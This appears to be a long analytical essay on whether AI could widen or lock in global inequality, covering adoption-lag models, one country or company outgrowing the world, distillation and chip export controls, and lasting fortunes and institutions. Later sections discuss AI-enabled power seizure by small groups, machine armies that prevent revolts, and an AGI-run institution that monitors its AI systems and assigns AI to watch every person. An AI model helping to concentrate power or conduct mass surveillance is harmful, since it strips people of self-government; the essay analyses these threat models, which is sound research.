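The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply than a worker, and machines get cheaper every year. Some tasks are easy to automate and some are very hard, but most are in between. The fraction of tasks that machines do therefore rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, along an S-curve. If *f* is that fraction and *A* is how productive workers are, output is

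$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{AL}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

As *f* rises, a shortage of workers limits production less, so adding capital raises output more and the economy grows faster. Latham-Proença assumes that the leading economies grow at 2% a year before the takeoff and 18% once machines do every task. Automating half of the tasks that people do today would raise growth to 7.7%, and automating three quarters would raise it to 12.1%.

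Poor countries follow the same S-curve some years later, mainly because their workers are cheaper and machines cost more to buy and run there. In an example from Coefficient Giving, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves a Seattle employer $15,000 if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the same robot loses $48,000. The employer in Lilongwe waits until robots are cheaper. The length of the wait is

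$$D = h \log_2 R$$

where *h* is the time in which machine costs halve, and *R* is how many times more expensive machines are, relative to labour, than in the leading economies. If costs halve every three years and *R* is 10, the lag *D* is about ten years. Wages alone would exaggerate *R*. Latham-Proença notes that a Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what a Seattle accountant earns but also gets through fewer accounts. On the other hand, expensive loans, unreliable electricity and a lack of engineers all make machines more costly to use in poor countries.

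If a country stays a fixed number of years behind the leading economy, the income gap between them widens when growth speeds up. When the leader grows at 2% a year, a country ten years behind has to grow by a factor of about 1.2 to reach the leader's present income. When the leader grows at 18% a year, the factor is about 5. Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists riding thirty seconds apart, who spread out along the road when they reach a descent.

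In the central scenario, the takeoff lasts 15 years, the lag is 10 years and growth reaches 18%. The model compares incomes with and without the lag for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is now about $4,200 a year. The gap widens for 25 years, until these countries have finished their own takeoff. AI adds 16 percentage points to growth, so by then their average income would have been $e^{0.16 \times 10} = 4.95$ times as high without the lag.

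Coefficient Giving values the total shortfall at about $1.2 quadrillion in today's terms, compared with annual world output of about $110 trillion. Cutting the adoption lag from ten years to nine would be worth about $42.6 trillion, and each further year cut would be worth more.

"A fifth" means a fifth of what incomes would have been without the lag, not a fifth of today's incomes. Under the model's equations, average income in the poorer countries would reach about $22,000 after 25 years with the lag and about $108,000 without it. With no AI boost, it would reach about $7,800. In the central scenario, people in poor countries become much richer but still fall far behind those in rich countries.

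The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed lag and growth rate. The table applies the same formula to other values and shows how many times higher incomes would be without the lag, once the gap has stopped widening.

| Tasks automated, of those people do today | Growth after takeoff | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Three quarters | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
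| All | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 25 |

The 18% is the least certain of these numbers. Latham-Proença takes it from a simulation by Korinek and Suh in which the economy ends up investing 56% of its output, and he says the figure is neither an empirical estimate nor his own precise forecast. He also says that a very fast takeoff and a very long lag don't fit together well, because falling machine costs both speed up the takeoff and shorten the lag.

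The model also depends on robots that can do most physical work. Coefficient Giving accepts that if AI automated only cognitive work, growth would level off much earlier, and poor countries could benefit from specialising in physical work for export because they have so many young workers. If robots arrive long after AI has automated office work, poor countries might catch up considerably before full automation and enter it with more capital.

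### How long the lag might be

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) provides the best historical evidence on lags. It covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. For each technology, it compares the curves that show how use grew in different countries. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country uses it less, even allowing for its income.

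Comin and Mestieri Ferrer found that poor countries now get new technologies much sooner than they used to. An earlier version of their paper (2013) gives two examples. Indonesia adopted steam and motor ships 131 years after Britain, while Vietnam adopted personal computers 11 years after the United States. But the gap has widened in how much countries use a technology once they have it. On average, non-Western countries use technologies about half as intensively as Western ones.

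Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in when technologies reached countries and how widely they were used explain about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low use in the twentieth. So early access to AI wouldn't be enough for a poor country to keep up.

Latham-Proença bases his ten-year lag on this work. Slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. He adds a few years because poor countries also use technologies less, and he treats lags of 15 or 20 years as real possibilities. But none of the 25 technologies offered growth of 18% a year. The prospect of such fast growth might make countries adopt AI sooner, though it would do little for a country that lacked electricity or couldn't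 get the machines.

AI shows the same pattern of early arrival and low use. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in developed countries used a generative AI tool, compared with 15.4% in developing countries, according to Microsoft estimates in The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). iAfrica puts the figure at 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya and below 8% in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda. These are modelled estimates, which Microsoft bases on usage data from its own products and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices, according to its *Global AI adoption in 2025*.

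The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries widened by 1.5 percentage points from the second half of 2025, but this is weak evidence that poor countries are falling further behind. Use rose by 2.8 points in rich countries, which implies a rise of 1.3 points in poor ones, so the ratio between them hardly changed, going from about 1.75 to 1.79. Even if poor countries were following the same S-curve of adoption a few years later, the gap in percentage points would widen until use in rich countries began to level off.

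What people use AI for matters more than whether they have tried it. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank data story (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), warns of a permanent global divide and reports that AI has barely reached most workplaces in poorer countries. One reason is that people there do different work. *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF paper on Sub-Saharan Africa (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that present-day AI can do little for about 80% of the region's jobs, many of them in farming. In Europe, the figure is about 45%.

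Under current conditions, Schindler and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity in Sub-Saharan Africa by only 0.2% in total over ten years, compared with about 1% in Europe. If countries adopted AI quickly and removed the main obstacles, the gain could reach 2.1%, and GDP could be about 4% higher after a decade. These estimates are far smaller than Coefficient Giving's because Schindler and colleagues don't assume anything close to full automation. Their high estimate is about ten times the low one, which suggests that policy could make a large difference.

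### Leapfrogging and cheap expertise

Optimists hope that poor countries will leapfrog, or skip a stage of development that rich countries went through. Mobile phones are the standard example. Sub-Saharan Africa largely bypassed landlines, and services such as Kenya's M-Pesa, which lets people send and store money by phone, reached households that banks had never served. Schindler and colleagues report that Africa now has about 1.2 billion of the world's 2.1 billion registered mobile-money accounts. They also cite AI farming advice, some of it sent by text message, that has raised yields and incomes by more than 10%.

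But mobile phones spread because putting up a mast costs less than running a wire to every house. Robots and data centres are expensive, and they depend on infrastructure that poor countries lack. Schindler and colleagues report that 78% of firms in Sub-Saharan Africa have regular power cuts, and that the average loss is 8.4% of annual sales. Mobile networks cover 86% of the region's population, yet only 38% of people in Africa used the internet in 2024. Foreign investors are starting to build, and their plans include a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, but the five largest technology companies expect to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

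Mobile phones did not make Africa catch up either. Latham-Proença cites World Bank data showing that income per person in Sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2024, while it rose by about 1.9% a year in the United States. Africa might have done worse without phones, but a technology can spread quickly and improve many lives without closing the income gap.

A better reason for optimism is that AI is partly a form of knowledge. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. A trained model meets the first condition, since a clinic in Malawi can use the same model as a hospital in Boston. It meets the second only if its developer publishes it. Poor countries have always needed know-how as well as machines to catch up, and they have had to acquire it slowly, through schooling and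 experience. Cheap AI systems that can do the work of engineers, agronomists and managers could supply much of that know-how at once.

Korinek and Stiglitz are less hopeful that poor countries can catch up. In the past, governments paid for much of the research behind new technologies, and poor countries could use the results, but private companies hold much of the knowledge and data behind AI. Schindler and colleagues think openly published models and paid online services could make it cheaper to start using AI, but that the computing power for advanced systems may remain expensive and concentrated in a few places. Even a free model needs chips and electricity to run, and computing capacity being used for one person's question isn't available for another's.

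Cheap expertise would also help people in ways that income figures don't measure. A free and accurate diagnosis improves someone's life even if it adds nothing to GDP. If the best AI services were nearly free everywhere, a fivefold gap in income would overstate the gap in living standards. Coefficient Giving replies that people would still need money to buy the other things AI made possible. For example, a patient with a free diagnosis would still have to pay for the medicine.

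The effect of cheap expertise on growth depends on what holds poor countries back. If they mainly lack know-how, AI could help them catch up faster than any country has before. If they mainly lack machines, power stations and credit, free advice will help only a little. Coefficient Giving expects most of the gains during the transition to come from expensive machines. This is plausible for a period when robots are taking over physical work, but Coefficient Giving assumes it in its model and does not test it.

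### When the gap would be permanent

Coefficient Giving describes four possible futures after the 25-year window.

In the first, which it calls the plateau, growth stays high everywhere and the gap stays at about fivefold. In the fade, the AI boost is temporary. The leaders slow down first, the poorer countries keep growing quickly for a few more years, and the gap caused by the lag closes. In the singularity, growth keeps accelerating and the gap widens without limit, unless the world becomes so rich that differences in income stop mattering. In the convergence, poorer countries grow faster than the leaders while growth is still high, which closes the gap.

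The gap is permanent in the plateau and keeps widening in the singularity. The model leads to the plateau, but only because it contains nothing that could close the gap. It leaves out trade, migration and cross-border investment, any of which could narrow or widen the gap. Latham-Proença says the model leaves open both eventual convergence and permanent lock-in.

The plateau is also unlikely to be permanent. An economy that grew at 18% a year for a century would become about 15 million times larger. Long before thousands of years had passed, the leaders would run into limits on land, energy or materials and slow down. The plateau would then turn into the fade, and a country ten years behind the leaders would reach the same point ten years after them.

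A more serious worry is that some countries might never complete the curve. Coefficient Giving notes that income per person in Britain was about 5 times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began. About 670 million people still live without electricity, 85% of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. Schindler and colleagues report that population growth cancels out most of the new connections, so the number of people without power falls by only about 5 million a year. At that rate, connecting everyone in the region would take more than a century.

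Latham-Proença accepts that the AI boost could be smaller in poor countries as well as later, but his model leaves out this possibility. If a poor country stopped after automating three quarters of the tasks its people do today, while the leaders automated all of them, it would grow at 12.1% a year and the leaders at 18%. The gap would then double about every 12 years while those rates lasted. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries not only adopt technologies later but also use them less intensively, which makes a smaller and later boost more plausible than a delay alone.

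Even so, a lag does not by itself lock in inequality. A country that is ten years behind can expect to reach the leaders' present income in ten years, and its government can shorten the wait by building power stations or making it cheaper to borrow. A country that has stopped partway along the curve, as South Korea once had, is in a worse position, but nothing in these models prevents it from starting again. The gap would become locked in only if something blocked these remedies. The leaders could do that if they used their ten years' head start to take control of the land, energy or weapons that the others would need, and growth of 18% a year might give them the means.

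## Whether one country could outgrow all the others

A country that led in AI might gain that kind of control just by growing faster than everyone else. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether such a country could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

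### How accelerating growth widens a lead

Under exponential growth, an economy grows by the same percentage every year. American output is about eight times British output, and that ratio will stay the same if both countries grow at the same rate.

Growth is superexponential when the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson thinks full automation could cause this, because a country where machines do all the work could keep adding machines without running short of workers. He notes, though, that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

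If the new machines only did what the old ones did, growth would be fast but steady, because doubling the machines would double output. Growth accelerates if some of the machines do research that makes all of them more productive. The acceleration therefore depends heavily on new ideas, which other countries can copy more easily than factories.

Davidson illustrates the effect with a hyperbolic equation:

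$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here *Y*(*t*) is a country's output after *t* years, *Y*₀ is its output at the start, and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite when *kY*₀*t* reaches 1, which is the country's blow-up point. A real economy would run out of energy or materials before that point, but the equation might describe its growth reasonably well until it did.

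Suppose one country produces 2 units and grows at 3% a year, while another produces 1 unit and grows at 1.5%. The larger country would reach its blow-up point in about 33 years.

| Time elapsed, as a share of the time to the larger country's blow-up | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 90% | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 99% | 200 | 1.98 | 101 |

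The smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, always 33 years behind. The fixed adoption lag in Coefficient Giving's model has the same effect, except that growth there levels off at 18% and the gap stops widening. Here growth keeps accelerating, so the same delay produces an ever-larger gap.

Even a much shorter delay could be decisive. If the leader starts out 50% larger and both countries grow at about 3%, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

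### Trade and self-sufficiency

In the equation, each country grows on its own. Real countries trade, and a group of countries that trade freely and share technology grows more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could together form an economy three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest.

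He thinks the United States might outgrow the rest of the world through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's rose by a similar factor today, the United States would reach about 70% of world output and China about two thirds. One example spread over four centuries is weak evidence for this, especially since Britain never came near half of world output.

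A bloc could start closer to the threshold. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half of world output. But under his equation, a bloc with a bare majority gains share very slowly at first. If it started with 50.5%, it would have to grow about 4,900-fold before it produced 99% of the total, compared with about 74-fold for a country that started with 70%. The bloc might well run into physical limits before it got that far.

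No country makes everything it needs, either. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories like TSMC's in Taiwan, and a country that stopped trading would have to reinvent much of what those companies know. Davidson replies that the loss of output might be brief. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

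This reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. A country without ASML's machines might lose much more than a country that has them. ASML could also demand a large share of the profits for its cooperation, or wait a few months and deal with the next company to build an equally good AI. It would therefore be much easier for the United States and its allies to outgrow their rivals together than for the United States to outgrow its allies too.

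### Keeping technology from spreading

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology, which has made catch-up growth possible in the past. If a developer sells access to its model, followers can train their own AI on the model's answers. They can also buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

He also expects the leading country's own companies to spread its technology. Suppose American companies have AI that can design much better robots. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries, so the AI would be worth most if its owners sold its services there. It might teach workers in a German factory to build the robots, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed to sell this service, the German company might keep most of the profit.

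An American government that wanted to outgrow Germany would have to forbid such deals, even though they would make both countries richer. Other German companies also learn something about the technology from each deal, and the American seller has no reason to charge for that. So deals that are good for the American companies making them could reduce America's share of the world economy.

Davidson therefore thinks a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, using obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. He thinks the United States and its allies would be more likely to make it against authoritarian countries, by extending their current restrictions on AI chips.

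Such a bloc could later split in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares of the economy could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first breakaway. Davidson answers that some people would take the risk, and that members might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

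Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single AI project could plausibly get far enough ahead to take over the world. He claimed that a 30-year technological lead was enough for world conquest during the Industrial Revolution. He assumed that progress would be 10 to 100 times faster with AI, so a lead of four months to three years might be enough. He argued that leaks and spying would not speed up to match, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb.

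England tried to hoard its industrial technology and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks one AI project would be much easier to seal off than a whole economy.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo described what he called a big mistake in his earlier argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. And if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research speeds up its rivals almost as much, so the leader's advantage in time shrinks dramatically. He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research could probably get far enough ahead, but his revised argument is much weaker for a company that produces only a small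 part of the world's progress.

Automating research could make hoarding technology easier, because fewer people would know anything worth leaking. Followers who relied on human engineers might also copy too slowly. By the time they had reproduced one of the leader's robots, it could be several generations out of date. But followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's wouldn't have to rely on human engineers. AI could speed up copying as much as invention, and a follower with a sample to study has a head start on anyone designing from nothing.

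### How fast AI spreads now

So far, followers have stayed close behind the leader in AI itself. The research group Epoch AI finds that the United States has produced every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Another measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. In cyber skills, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in these skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

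*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts their lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. Companies that withheld their best models would also have longer leads than comparisons of released models suggest.

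The effect of a seven-month lag depends on how fast economies grow. If two economies were otherwise alike, the leader would have about 2% more output than the follower at 3% annual growth, 1.5 times as much if output doubled every year, and 128 times as much if it doubled every month. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, a follower seven months behind would be at a disadvantage but could still compete.

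But copying a model doesn't provide the chips to run it. If AI systems do the work, a country with an equally good model and a tenth of the chips has roughly a tenth of the AI workforce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A country whose models are only slightly behind can therefore be much further behind in how much work its AI systems could do.

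#### Distillation

American officials say Chinese companies have kept up largely through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. American developers don't allow access from China, so the companies allegedly used grey-market intermediaries and shared premium subscriptions among teams.

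China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to the Associated Press's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Some of the agencies' details also look wrong. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until late September that year.

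If the agencies are broadly right, blocking customers in China didn't stop American technology from reaching Chinese developers. A leader could cut off this supply by not selling access to its best models to anyone, but it would lose a lot of revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that companies that distil American models can never overtake them. Even so, those companies could stay close enough to prevent the United States from outgrowing China.

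#### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but not consistently. In January 2026, it began to consider applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip that Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) describes as roughly 18 months behind the company's best. By May, the Commerce Department had received requests to sell more than 3.4 million of these and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties and had approved 879,868, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

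Many of those chips may never reach China. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them, and China has limited imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which a rule in force since 19 November restricts. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also formally repeals a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced. This removes the export control on model weights, the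 numbers that make up a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

These controls fall well short of the coordinated effort Davidson has in mind. Bessent said in November that no further chip restrictions were needed. A week earlier, he had blamed the Commerce Department for letting chips leak to China, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Meanwhile, the official in charge of export controls had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

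The November rule could nonetheless slow other countries' catch-up growth. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials fear the chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule therefore makes it easier for these countries to host American-owned data centres than to build their own. Under full automation, most of the profits would go to the data centres' owners.

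### Claiming the solar system

Even a huge economic lead might fade, as Coefficient Giving describes, because other countries could catch up once the leader reached the limits of its growth. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could prevent them from catching up by taking resources that nobody owns yet, above all the sun's energy.

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country could collect the rest, and materials didn't run short, output could grow about a billionfold. If the leader produces 90% of world output when this becomes possible, and countries divide the solar system in proportion to their economies, the leader gets 90% of the energy. Even if other countries copy its technology, they have only the remaining 10%, so the lead no longer disappears when progress stops.

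In this example, the scramble for space doesn't increase the leader's share. A country with 60% of world output would take 60% of the solar system, which would make its existing lead permanent.

One country could outgrow all the others if it reached space first and took nearly everything there. For example, if machines in space could build copies of themselves and doubled in number every month, a country that started seven months early would have 128 times as many machines as the next. Davidson considers such a winner-takes-all race plausible but doesn't try to settle how likely it is. Countries that saw it coming would have strong reason to prevent it, unless the leader could convincingly promise to respect their independence.

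Rival countries might also have the means to stop one country from outgrowing them. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia, because Russia has nuclear weapons. A country that had moved most of its industry into space, or could reliably shoot down missiles, would have less to fear, but its rivals could act before it got that far. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also bars countries from claiming territory in space, though no such rule bars a country from outgrowing others on Earth.

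### Who would come out ahead

This would not necessarily preserve today's ranking of rich and poor countries. In Davidson's equation, a country's growth depends on its total output, not its output per person. If every country grew alone, India would grow faster than Switzerland because India's economy is several times larger, even though the average Indian is far poorer. If China led in AI and kept the technology to itself, it could overtake every country that is now richer per person.

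With trade, much would depend on which countries the leading bloc let in. A poor country inside the bloc could share in its growth, while a rich one outside could become insignificant. This gives today's rich countries an advantage, but more because most of them are already American allies than because they are rich.

Even a company might outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If it could double that capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because governments would try to stop it. However, he later raised his estimate of how fast the machines might multiply. If it happened, the company's owners would become richer than everyone else, including most of today's rich.

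## What could make an unequal distribution permanent

Most of the great fortunes and empires of the past did not last. The AI researcher Paul Christiano observes in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014) that who was rich a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on who is rich now. Fortunes made from AI would not last either, unless AI removed the usual causes of such losses, which were death, spendthrift heirs, new businesses, war, revolution, foreign intervention and new technology. Writers on lock-in argue that AI might remove each of these, but some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

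### Spendthrift heirs and new businesses

Forbes magazine has listed the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, found that only 34 people from the first list were still on it in 2014. Counting relatives with the same surname, 69 of the original families remained, holding 39% of the list's total wealth. On average, the families on any year's list held less than half of the list's wealth 23 years later.

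The minimum fortune needed to make the list rose eightfold after inflation, so a family that barely qualified in 1982 could have become seven times richer and still dropped off. Much of the turnover came from newcomers getting richer faster rather than from heirs wasting their fortunes.

Turnover among the richest families has also slowed. *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400* (Fernholz and Hagler, 2024) followed the 200 richest families from 1985 to 2020. The correlation between a family's rank in one year and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to above 0.7 after 2010, where 1 would mean no family changed places. Far fewer new families entered the top 100. Part of the change may only reflect Forbes getting better at finding rich people.

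Most of the largest American fortunes still come from new businesses, and the Cato Institute reports that two-thirds of the people on the Forbes list count as self-made. But Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017) found that, other things being equal, heirs are more likely than self-made entrepreneurs to stay on the list. Inheritance may also be growing in importance. Fortune (2023) reports a UBS estimate that 53 heirs received about $151 billion in one year, while 84 new self-made billionaires made $141 billion.

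Trammell and Patel expect new businesses to stop making newcomers rich once machines do the work of entrepreneurs. Christiano extends this argument to luck. Even if accidents still let some people pick up wealth that others lose, machines in an automated economy would do most of the searching for such chances, so whoever owned 1% of the machines would on average get 1% of the windfalls. The argument is strong for a fully automated economy, but not for the years before full automation.

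Some heirs might still squander their inheritances after full automation, but this would no longer make wealth more equal. Today, an heir who wastes her inheritance can get a job, and her children can start a business. Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation neither she nor her descendants could ever recover. The money she spent would go mostly to the owners of the machines that made what she bought, so her spending would leave wealth more concentrated.

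High investment returns would do more to keep heirs out of poverty than to preserve their share of total wealth. Arnott and colleagues list ten things that shrink fortunes, including taxes, fees, bad investments, gifts to charity and division among children. If each takes one percentage point a year, a fortune earning 5% halves in about 14 years. With the same losses, a fortune earning 50% would grow by 40% a year and double about every two years. But if other owners' fortunes grew by 45% a year, it would still halve relative to theirs about every 20 years.

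### Trusts and owners who never die

A rich person who doesn't trust her heirs can leave her money in a trust, whose managers must follow the terms she sets. The English merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left more than £600,000 and some land. His will told his trustees to reinvest all the income until every child, grandchild and great-grandchild alive at his death had died, by which time the fund might have reached £14 million. The courts upheld the will, but Parliament restricted such arrangements in 1800. In the 1850s people were still fighting in court over who the heirs were. A fund earning 50% a year would grow by the same proportion in about eight years.

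Trammell and Patel expect more people to bind their heirs in this way once a splurge becomes impossible to undo. AI could help, because an AI trustee may be easier to commit to a policy than a human one. Charitable foundations could also own a growing share of all wealth. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow the growth of a foundation earning 50% a year.

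A trust lasts only as long as the law protects it. One to two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished the fee tail, a form of ownership that kept land within a family line. The Scottish Law Commission's reasons for limiting how long trusts last and how much they accumulate include preventing "dead hand" control and vast fortunes for people not yet born. AI could solve the problem of unreliable trustees, but legislators could still change the law.

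If medicine ended ageing, or if people could run copies of their minds on computers, an owner could keep her fortune indefinitely without dividing it among heirs or paying inheritance tax. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that some rich people might use artificial wombs to have thousands of children and split their fortunes among them. But others wouldn't, and their fortunes would stay whole.

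Long lives would also create a lasting wealth gap between generations. Young people today catch up with their elders by saving their wages, and without wages they would depend on gifts. Alexander imagines a state that pays everyone $50,000 a year and a brief boom in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of her first payment would have $25 million after one year. People born after the boom could never match her wealth, even if she had been poor when it began.

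### War, revolution and new technology

Even the best-managed fortune depends on a state to protect it, and states fall. Finnveden and colleagues describe the main reasons in *AGI and Lock-in*. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

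Under a world government, there would be no foreign powers to intervene. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adds that countries could also keep what they had without a world government if defence became permanently much easier than attack. He acknowledges that earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. The case that AI would end foreign intervention is weak because it depends on either a world government or a permanent advantage for defenders, and full automation by itself brings about neither.

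The argument that AI could prevent successful revolutions is stronger. Revolts and coups often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. Rulers with armies and police forces of machines wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, provided the machines obeyed reliably and the rulers got them before their opponents did.

Ending ageing would prolong dictators' rule less than one might expect. It would make succession rarer, and the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons.

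New technology has unsettled societies by changing who can grow rich and which ideas spread. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. MacAskill expects such upheavals to stop at technological maturity, when people have invented essentially everything they can. Before then, however, AI would probably make technology change faster than ever, which would make old fortunes less secure. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a group that already controlled nearly everything could survive new inventions because none would help a powerless rival enough, though this wouldn't protect one rich family among many.

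### An institution that could last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues' argument that AGI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years has three parts.

The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. An institution with AGI could store a mind that had learned in detail what its founders wanted. It could also protect that mind from decay by keeping several digital copies and comparing them. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point before the next check, and errors are independent. If the institution keeps nine copies and goes by the majority, the chance of a wrong result at that point is about one in 80 million.

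The institution would then have to carry out those goals faithfully. In hard cases, it could start fresh copies of the original mind, tell each one the facts in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. MacAskill compares this to bringing back Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. For everyday work, the institution could test its AI systems in simulations, reset them often to a version it trusted, and have other systems watch them. It could also use slow and expensive methods of control, because it wouldn't have to compete with anyone.

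Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster destroys civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give civilisation only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The institution would therefore have to be much sturdier than human society. Finnveden and colleagues think it would be, since machines don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun.

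To deal with human enemies, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computer chips with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade, and a thousandfold fall would cut that to $88 a year. The institution might not need to watch everyone if it could stop people from building very destructive weapons or founding a rival power in space.

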